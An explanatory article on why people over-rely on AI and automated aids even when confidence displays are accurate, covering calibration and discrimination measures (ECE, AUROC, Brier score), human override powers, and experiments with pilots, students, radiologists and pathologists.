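# Human override when people over-rely on AI despite accurate confidence displays

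## What are confidence displays, over-reliance and human override?

Many AI systems accompany each output with a confidence display, a number, label or phrase that indicates how likely the output is to be correct, and let a person accept or refuse the output. Human override is the person's power to reject, change, stop or reverse what the system recommends or does. In principle, people can use the display to judge when to doubt an output, and then override it if necessary.

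Suppose a clerk works with an AI system that reads paper invoices and fills in the amount to pay. For one invoice, the screen shows £1,480 with the label "95% likely to be correct", but the total printed on the invoice is £1,840. The clerk sees both numbers, assumes the system found a discount, and clicks "accept", although typing in the right amount would take only a few seconds. The label was accurate even though this amount was wrong, because about 95 in 100 of the outputs that the system labels 95% are correct. Confidence that matches accuracy in this way is called calibrated.

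### The terms

The clerk over-relied on the AI, which means accepting its output when the evidence, the stakes and the effort of checking called for checking or rejecting it. A wrong output is neither necessary nor sufficient for over-reliance. A clerk who accepts a misread 40p receipt has not over-relied if there was no sign of an error and checking would have taken an hour. Ignoring a £100,000 mismatch is over-reliance even if the misprint turns out to be in the paper and the AI's output was correct.

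Experimenters can seldom judge the stakes and the effort of checking in each case, so most use simpler measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In a fuller sense, under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI outputs that the person should have accepted, as when a clerk retypes every total by hand and makes more mistakes than the system does. The distinction predates modern AI. In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of automation "disuse", and traced disuse largely to false alarms.

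Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. After a few months, the clerk stops looking at the paper and checks only whether the screen shows a high percentage. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a real case with more serious results. Faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, because its users accepted its output despite substantial evidence against it.

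Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation, as when the clerk pays £1,480. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. If the same system also checks for duplicate invoices and misses one, the clerk makes an omission error by paying it twice. The difference matters for confidence displays because a wrong recommendation appears on the screen with a percentage and a button to refuse it, while a missed duplicate produces no warning, so the clerk has nothing to doubt or reject.

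### Forms of override

When an AI system only gives advice, a person can reject the recommendation or edit it, as the clerk would by correcting the amount. When the system acts by itself, a person can stop it partway or take over, like a pilot who disconnects the autopilot. Someone may also be able to reverse the decision later, for instance by sending the missing £360. The EU's AI Act covers most of this range for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, as published by the European Commission, a system's overseers must be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. The article also lists automation bias as a tendency they should remain aware of.

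These powers require different things of the person using them. To reject an answer, a person only needs to doubt it, but to edit it they need a better one. Taking over requires skill and usually quick action. Reversal works only if the effect can still be undone, as with an underpayment but not a dose of medicine.

People also move from one form of override to another. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder, reports figures from the AI company Anthropic on Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. New users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, users' interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users switching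 from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. If that is right, a fall in one kind of override doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped supervising.

People who can override an AI do not always do so. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of its plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone does not prove over-reliance.

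In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI system gave them advice without a confidence figure, and it was right in 75% of cases. Participants were always free to decide against the advice, and they did so in 30.5% of cases, more often than the AI was wrong. Yet they still accepted about 61% of the wrong advice, and roughly two-thirds of their overrides were of correct advice. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could separate "corrective" overrides of wrong advice from "detrimental" overrides of correct advice, which a bare count of overrides mixes together.

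### How experiments measure reliance

In most experiments on AI advice, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 studies they examined.

The first answer is there to settle an ambiguity. If a person's final answer matches the AI's, the person may have deferred to the AI or may have thought the same all along. The main measure therefore looks only at cases of disagreement. The switch rate is the share of cases, among those in which person and AI first disagree, in which the person changes to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula under the name "switch fraction":

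switch rate = (decisions switched to agree with the AI) ÷ (decisions with initial disagreement)

An invented example shows how this differs from other common measures. A person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The person and the AI initially disagree on 40 questions. The person switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the 28 where the AI is right and on 6 of the 12 where it is wrong. On the other 60 questions, they agree from the start, with 52 answers right and 8 wrong, and the person keeps the shared answer. This last assumption is realistic, because participants in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), an experiment that displayed the AI's uncertainty, rarely changed an answer that the AI had confirmed.

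| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction: final answers that match the AI's, out of all answers | (60 + 24) ÷ 100 | 84% |
| Switch rate | 24 ÷ 40 | 60% |
| Switch rate where the AI was right | 18 ÷ 28 | 64% |
| Switch rate where the AI was wrong | 6 ÷ 12 | 50% |
| Over-reliance score: wrong final answers, out of all cases with wrong advice | (6 + 8) ÷ 20 | 70% |
| Under-reliance score: wrong final answers, out of all cases with correct advice | 10 ÷ 80 | 12.5% |

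A careful person and an overly trusting one could both have an overall switch rate of 60%. Splitting the rate by whether the AI was right is more informative, and here it shows that the person barely tells good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports acceptance separately for correct and incorrect AI advice.

The over-reliance score, which follows the formula in *Beyond Recommender* (2024), is higher than any of the switch rates because it includes the 8 questions that the person would have got wrong without help. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) warns that such scores ignore whether the person was right at first. The definition of the switch fraction also varies. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines it as the proportion of cases in which participants changed their answer to match the AI's, without mentioning prior disagreement. Read literally, that definition would change the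 60% in the example to 24%. Figures from different papers can be compared only after checking what each one divides by.

Another limit of the design is that people must answer before they see any advice, which the clerk never did. The invoice system showed its answer and its 95% confidence from the start, as most working systems do, and a person who has not yet formed a view may defer to the AI more easily. Some experiments, including the used-car study, also show advice from the start, but then researchers can't observe whether people switched answers. For such data, *Beyond AI advice* infers acceptance from a comparison group that answered without AI. Nearly all of this work also relies on lay participants, who made up the sample in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

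### From control rooms to AI advice

Concern about human override is older than AI advice. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of it and deals mainly with industrial process plants. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove as much of the operator's work as they can. The operator keeps the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and must also check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

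Automation damages the ability to do either. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may make the process oscillate when taking the controls. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators running a plant by hand also keep a mental picture of its current state, and Bainbridge noted that they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build it. An operator called in suddenly lacks this picture and has to take over after something has already gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

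Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

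Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A firm installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. When the computer weighs more factors, and faster, than anyone can follow, the operator can only check whether a decision looks acceptable, using the same judgement the firm found inadequate.

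She recommended regular hands-on practice or simulator training for operators, rather than removing them, and automatic shutdown for failures too fast for a person to handle. She thought people were impressive problem-solvers when they were not pressed for time. Not all of her argument applies to AI advice. The clerk, for example, is in no hurry and needs no rare skill to compare two numbers. The part about judgement applies best, in cases where the AI is better than its user at the task and the user has nothing like the clerk's invoice to check its answer against.

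In the 1990s researchers studied the question in simulated cockpits. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment close to the clerk's situation. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid's instructions were correct 94% of the time. When an instruction contradicted the instruments, the students still followed it about two times out of three.

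When asked afterwards, those students put the accuracy of the aid's instructions at about 82% on average, well below the true figure. They had seen some of its errors by then, which may have lowered their estimates, and checking the gauges took attention away from the joystick task. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people follow wrong advice only because they overestimate the aid's accuracy. Displaying the correct percentage may not stop them, since they can follow wrong advice even while underestimating the aid.

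With AI advice, the problem has since spread beyond control rooms to people without operator training and to questions they can't check against an instrument. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants almost stopped withholding judgement and became more confident once they had access to AI advice, although the advice was usually wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right, so feedback may be part of the remedy.

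A permanent override therefore seems least useful to the people it is meant to protect, those who trust the system too much. To use it, a person must first suspect that a particular output is wrong, and over-reliant people either do not suspect this or do not act on the suspicion. People who distrust the system will use the override readily, including when the system is right. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

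## What does an accurate confidence figure leave uncovered?

The "95% likely to be correct" on the clerk's screen describes a large group of invoices, but the clerk has to decide about one. How much the figure helps with that decision depends on how well the system sorts its answers into groups and on whatever information the clerk has that the system lacks.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if, for every confidence level c that it displays,

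P(correct | stated confidence c) = c

The left side is the probability that an answer is correct, given that the system displays it at c. Hardly any real system meets this condition exactly, so researchers measure how far it falls short, most often with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, giving bins with more answers more weight:

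ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a system displays 95% confidence on 800 answers, of which 90% are right, and 70% confidence on 200 answers, of which 70% are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04, or four percentage points.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Small samples make it even less reliable. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, a study in which laypeople screened photographs for skin cancer, measured its AI's calibration on 50 images in 10 bins, an average of five per bin. Recalibration cut the ECE from 0.11 to 0.06, but the study chose the method partly by its results on those same 50 images, so the true error may well be larger.

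Many developers don't publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in public reports on nine recent AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Anyone who wants to rely on such a model's stated confidence has to test it first.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Suppose the invoice system reads 1,000 invoices and shows 95% confidence on 800 of them and 70% on the other 200. It is calibrated, so about 40 of the 800 and 60 of the 200 are wrong. A rival system makes the same 100 errors but shows 90% on all 1,000. It is also calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 900 of its answers are right. A clerk with time to check 200 invoices would find about 60 errors by checking the first system's 70% group. With the rival system, the clerk would have to pick invoices at random and would find about 20.

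The rival's confidence figures lack discrimination, the ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The first system scores 0.72 and the rival 0.5.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Murphy with showing in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

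Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share correct, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between the share correct at each confidence level and the overall share correct. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and here it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) shows that this split follows from a standard result about variance. The total variation in outcomes equals the variation within the confidence groups plus the variation between them, which is resolution.

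For the two systems, and a third that is overconfident, the figures are:

| Display | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 800, 70% on 200 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.72 | 60 |
| 90% on all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 | about 20 |
| 99% on 800, 90% on 200 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.089 | 0.72 | 60 |

The overconfident system puts the same invoices in its lower group, so a clerk who starts there finds the same 60 errors. But a clerk who takes the 90% at face value may not check at all. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports language models with this fault, which combine strong discrimination with poor calibration. Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. Relabelling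 the overconfident system's 99% as 95% and its 90% as 70% would make it match the first system, but no relabelling would help a clerk choose among a thousand invoices all marked 90%.

A model can be calibrated without discrimination, the ability to separate its correct answers from its errors. For example, a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Writers on calibration sometimes confuse the two. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who give the 70% example, also compare two models that are each right 90% of the time, only one of which flags its errors, and call the difference calibration. They consider AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above errors, less useful in practice than calibration, but the ranking matters more to a clerk deciding which invoices to check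 first.

How a system arrives at its confidence can greatly affect how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen model 1,500 factual questions. When they had the model state the probability that its answer was right, the AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. When they had it answer each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence figure, the AUROC was 0.83.

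Even calibration and resolution together do not determine which display is better for a given user. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) points out that two sets of judgements with equal resolution can support opposite decisions. A fourth invoice system, also calibrated, might show 93.3% on 900 invoices and 60% on 100. Its resolution would be 0.010 and its Brier score 0.080, the same as the first system's. If checking is worthwhile only below 65%, the clerk would check 100 invoices with the fourth system and none with the first. If checking is worthwhile below 94%, the clerk could skip 800 invoices with the first system and none with the fourth.

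### Combining the figure with other evidence

The clerk can also look at the invoice. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the way to combine what the clerk sees with the figure on the screen:

posterior odds = c/(1 − c) × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds that the answer is right after the clerk takes the new evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. At 95% confidence, the odds before the new evidence are 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 to 1 in favour of the answer.

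Suppose every wrong amount differs from the printed total, and so do 2% of right amounts, because of discounts. Of the 800 invoices at 95% confidence, 40 have wrong amounts and 760 have right ones. All 40 wrong amounts and about 15 of the right ones differ from the printed total, so a mismatched amount has only about a 28% chance of being right. The clerk who saw £1,840 on paper and £1,480 on the screen should have doubted the screen, even though the 95% was accurate.

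Weaker evidence should not have this effect. If the amount merely looks low for that supplier, and this is three times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right, the chance that the answer is right falls only from 95% to about 86%. To bring a 95% answer down to even odds, the evidence must be 19 times as likely when the answer is wrong. The required ratio is about 2.3 for a 70% answer and 99 for a 99% answer.

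The formula gives the wrong result if the clerk counts the same evidence twice. A smudged total may be the reason the system showed 70% and not 95%, and a clerk who lowers that figure again for the smudge will doubt the answer too much. Strictly, both probabilities in the likelihood ratio should be calculated from answers with the same displayed confidence. Few users could know these probabilities, so in practice the formula is a guide to how strong a reason for doubt needs to be.

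A user's own information can reverse which labels they should trust more. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that in some situations the best policy places more trust in some lower-confidence predictions than in higher-confidence ones, and argues that even a rational user is unlikely to discover such a policy. Suppose the clerk is unsure of handwritten invoices. Of the 800 answers labelled 95%, 80 are for handwritten invoices, and 30 of those are wrong. Of the 200 labelled 70%, 100 are for handwritten invoices, and only 10 of those are wrong. Both labels are accurate overall, but for handwritten invoices the 95% answers are right 62.5% of the time and the 70% answers 90% of the time. The paper proposes calibrating the figure separately for each level of the user's own confidence, which guarantees that at least one best policy places more trust in higher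 figures.

People do not combine evidence in the ideal way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants saw calibrated AI assessments, and compares their judgements with what Bayes' rule would give. Participants responded to the AI's figure about as strongly as they should have but put too much weight on their own impressions, so their typical mistake was to rely on the AI too little. The paper attributes at least 7.7% of their wrong classifications to errors in combining the AI's figure with their own impressions.

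### What lies outside the figure

The confidence figure applies only to answers the system has given, not to problems it never raised. Suppose the invoice system flags 20 invoices as duplicates, each at 95%, and 19 of them are. The figure is accurate whether the clerk's pile contained 19 duplicates or 100. A developer could add a figure for unflagged invoices, such as "99% likely not to be a duplicate", but it would cover only the kinds of problem the system looks for, so an invoice from a nonexistent supplier could pass with an accurate 99% beside it.

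Some facts are available only to the user. For example, a supplier may have called the clerk that morning to say it had sent the wrong bill. The system can be right about what the invoice states, but the clerk still should not pay it.

An ambiguous question causes a similar problem. If the clerk asks for "the total" and the invoice lists one total before tax and another after, the system may correctly report one when the clerk meant the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty due to an ambiguous question from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge. Standard calibration measures treat the two alike, although more training data could reduce only the second. If a question is clear but the wrong one to ask, high confidence in the answer may be fully justified but useless.

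The figure also leaves out the cost of an error. Calibration depends on the number of mistakes, so the label would be equally accurate whether the 40 mistakes among the 800 answers were all on 40p receipts or all on the largest invoices of the year. A one-in-twenty chance of error may be acceptable for a receipt but not for a £100,000 payment.

Finally, a confidence figure is accurate only for cases like those used to measure it. Matta and colleagues stress that a figure is calibrated only for a particular set of cases, and that a system calibrated on the whole set can be badly wrong on part of it. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout, the answers labelled 95% might be right only 80% of the time until someone measures again. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can recalibrate when conditions change slowly, but this requires fresh cases with known answers. A person may notice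 the change before those are available. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there.

Experimenters can break calibration in the same way. If they choose test cases on which the AI errs more often than usual, a confidence figure that was accurate on the original data will be too high for the cases participants see, and trusting it will look like a worse policy than it would be in normal use.

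### When is accepting a wrong answer over-reliance?

A clerk who accepts all 800 answers at 95% will accept about 40 wrong amounts. If nothing about those invoices looked odd, and checking all 800 would have cost more than the errors did, accepting them was sensible and none of the 40 counts as over-reliance. Many studies would count all 40, since they treat any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. On the over-reliance score from the previous section, a clerk who checked and corrected the entire 70% group would still score 40%, because 40 of the 100 errors remain, and would have to check nearly everything to score zero.

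Fok and Weld object that such measures judge people by outcomes they could not have known. Two loan applications can be identical, with identical AI advice, but if one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They propose judging the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when, given the information available, the AI is likely to do better than the person. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time relies appropriately on an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the AI errs. This is an improvement, but it compares only the expected performance of the AI and the person, leaving out the time and effort checking takes and how much an error matters.

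Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that the outcome measure can also mislead about whether people rely on AI too much or too little. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. Yet in several such studies, researchers found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they would classify as over-reliance. The invented example of 100 yes-or-no questions in the previous section shows the same conflict. That person had an over-reliance score of 70% and got 76 answers right. Switching to the AI's answer at every disagreement would have given 80 right answers and an over-reliance score of 100%.

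Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and a loss from following it in the wrong cases. The second loss can be large even when the overall rate of following the AI looks right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Guo and colleagues measure both losses in payoffs, so following the AI adds little to the loss when the person was just as likely to be wrong.

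Judging single answers by their outcome can also distort the idea of calibration. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles with simulated AI advice. They called an item calibrated if the advice was right and confident or wrong and unconfident, and miscalibrated otherwise. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated items and by 2 on the others. But a system that is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence is wrong on the other 5%, and this study would label those errors miscalibrated. The result shows that people benefit when confidence matches whether each answer is right, but not how they would do with a calibrated display, which sometimes shows high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones.

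One alternative is to observe whether people check, which can be done without waiting for the automation to fail. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest recording whether users open sources or ask follow-up questions, since heavy reliance with little checking may indicate a problem even when the answers are right. An earlier study of automation, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, works out how often people in a flight simulation should look at each task and measures how much worse their actual pattern of looking performs.

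Counting accepted errors is still informative when people had good evidence against the advice and could easily have used it. Skitka's students, for example, could have caught the aid's mistakes by glancing at the gauges. But a layperson who accepts an AI's wrong assessment of a photograph of a mole may have had no better evidence.

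## How strong is automation bias, and whom does it affect?

Experimenters can run a clean test of over-reliance in a flight simulator by making an automated aid fail while the instruments next to it stay correct. Psychologists working with NASA ran the best-known of these experiments in the 1990s. Other researchers have since tested radiologists, pathologists and army cadets who receive advice from AI.

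### Pilots

The US National Transportation Safety Board had linked several accidents to misused checklists, and one proposed remedy was an electronic checklist that tracks skipped items. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied how these checklists affect pilots' decisions in a simulated engine shutdown. When the electronic checklist was wrong, 75% of the pilots using it followed it, while 25% of the pilots with a paper checklist made the same mistake. The effect of the electronic checklist is therefore closer to 50 percentage points than 75, since some pilots would have made the mistake without it.

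In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" airliners, whose instruments are mostly computer screens. When a false alert indicated an engine fire, every pilot shut down the engine. Afterwards, 67% of them remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

A pilot might reasonably shut down an engine on a single alert, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, while a fire could destroy the aircraft. The false memories are more worrying. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls them "phantom memory" and reports that pilots used the imagined signs to justify their decision. Pilots can therefore sincerely claim confirmation they never had, so people's own accounts of how carefully they check are an unreliable measure of over-reliance.

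Mosier takes the false memories as a sign that experience can work against pilots by making them see what they expect instead of what is there. She also warns that a cockpit display can look right when it is not, as in an Airbus A320 that crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew apparently meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same setting, "-33", meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The automation had not given wrong advice, but the settings for the two modes looked very similar.

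An attempt in the 1998 experiment to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

In another cockpit experiment, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested whether the form of the advice matters. They had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions. Ice can make either an aircraft's wing or its tailplane stall, and the two problems require nearly opposite responses. Some pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was, others had a command display, which showed how to respond, and a third group had neither. Correct information helped pilots handle the ice, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no display. The harm was greater with the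 command display.

This is weak evidence that a system should describe the situation and leave the choice of action to the person, because later research failed to replicate the difference between the two displays. Under that rule, the invoice system would show "total: £1,480" instead of "pay £1,480". The finding that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice is better supported, since it also appeared in the next experiment.

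### Students with and without an aid

Skitka's experiment with 80 students compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events across the flights. When the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone, the student had to press the right button. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six, so it was 94% reliable counting each type of error separately.

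Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students who had to watch the gauges themselves missed 0.18. The comparison shows that the aid caused these omission errors. Skitka scored the events leniently, counting any button press as noticing, but applied the same rule to both groups.

Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though they knew that the gauges and map were always right. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 46% followed five or six, so a few very trusting students do not account for the average.

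Even so, the aid improved performance overall:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events the aid missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about 6. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal version of the study, states in its abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true for the 12 events on which the aid failed, but not for the 100 events overall.

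The same figures give a rough idea of how unreliable an aid can be before it does more harm than good. The aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. If those effects stayed constant, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. The effects would probably change, because people who saw more failures might rely on the aid less. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, and an aid that fails mainly on the most dangerous events could do more harm than good at a much lower failure rate.

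The students did not always follow the aid, though their overall score of 88.7% was close to its 88%. They got wrong about five of the events that the aid had handled correctly, and responded correctly to nearly half of those it had not.

They also did not overestimate the aid. On average, they thought it announced events 81% of the time, which was too low, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much.

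Perceived reliability may still matter, but Skitka's report is inconsistent about how. According to the text, the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the table of correlations shows the opposite. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44) and missed fewer unannounced events (−0.35). The table is more plausible, and another passage in the text supports it. However, the students gave their estimates afterwards, and those who had caught several wrong instructions would naturally report more of them. It is therefore unclear whether low trust made students careful or careful students noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

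Errors were more closely related to how students saw their responsibility. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map followed more wrong instructions (0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). A person can know that an aid makes mistakes and still think it is the aid's job to watch for them. Again, these students may have been explaining their behaviour after the fact.

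A second experiment, with 144 students, found somewhat lower error rates. On average, the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Training them about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but adding a second crew member or prompting them to verify did not.

### Doctors

The strongest figures for AI advice come from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

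| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists did not rate the same images without suggestions, so part of the gap between the columns may be due to help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. Radiologists may also have given some wrong ratings without copying the suggestion. Still, a fall from about 80% to 20% would be hard to explain without a large effect of wrong advice.

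It is much less clear how large the effect would be in a hospital. The study did not use a real AI system, and the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the answers. With a more accurate system, radiologists would see fewer wrong suggestions, so the total harm should be smaller, but they might also be less prepared for each one.

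Radiologists also make omission errors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

As with Skitka's students, people can make such errors and still benefit overall from the aid. Sánchez also reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary screening.

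Language models can mislead doctors too. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model when they wished. One group saw the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other group, researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. This happened even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

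Checking the advice was harder for these physicians than for Skitka's students, who could look at a gauge. To check a suggested diagnosis, a doctor has to do much of the reasoning that the model was supposed to help with. Some of the doctors' errors may therefore reflect reasonable trust in a usually good source rather than a failure to use the evidence in front of them.

### Pathologists

The smallest figure comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with a real AI system. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can give a false result if a sample contains too little tumour DNA. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates. About half of those estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained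 substantial errors.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%, an expert switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that agreed with the AI. In 29 others, the AI's advice corrected a wrong answer. The experts' average error still fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, because an estimate can improve without crossing the 25% line.

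Skitka's students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, whereas the 7% for pathologists is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. The two figures therefore don't show that pathologists are ten times as resistant to wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found similar rates, from 6% to 11%, but these are rates of harm per case, so we can learn little from them about how people respond when advice is wrong.

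Even some of the 38 may not be due to the AI. People often give different estimates for the same image two weeks apart, and an answer of 27% can easily become 23%. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it can't separate such changes from the effect of advice. The same problem affects the 29 corrections.

A better measure of the AI's influence is how far the experts' estimates moved towards the AI's. In a statistical model of their final answers, the expert's original estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Splitting the difference with an adviser is often sensible, but the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was less accurate than their own.

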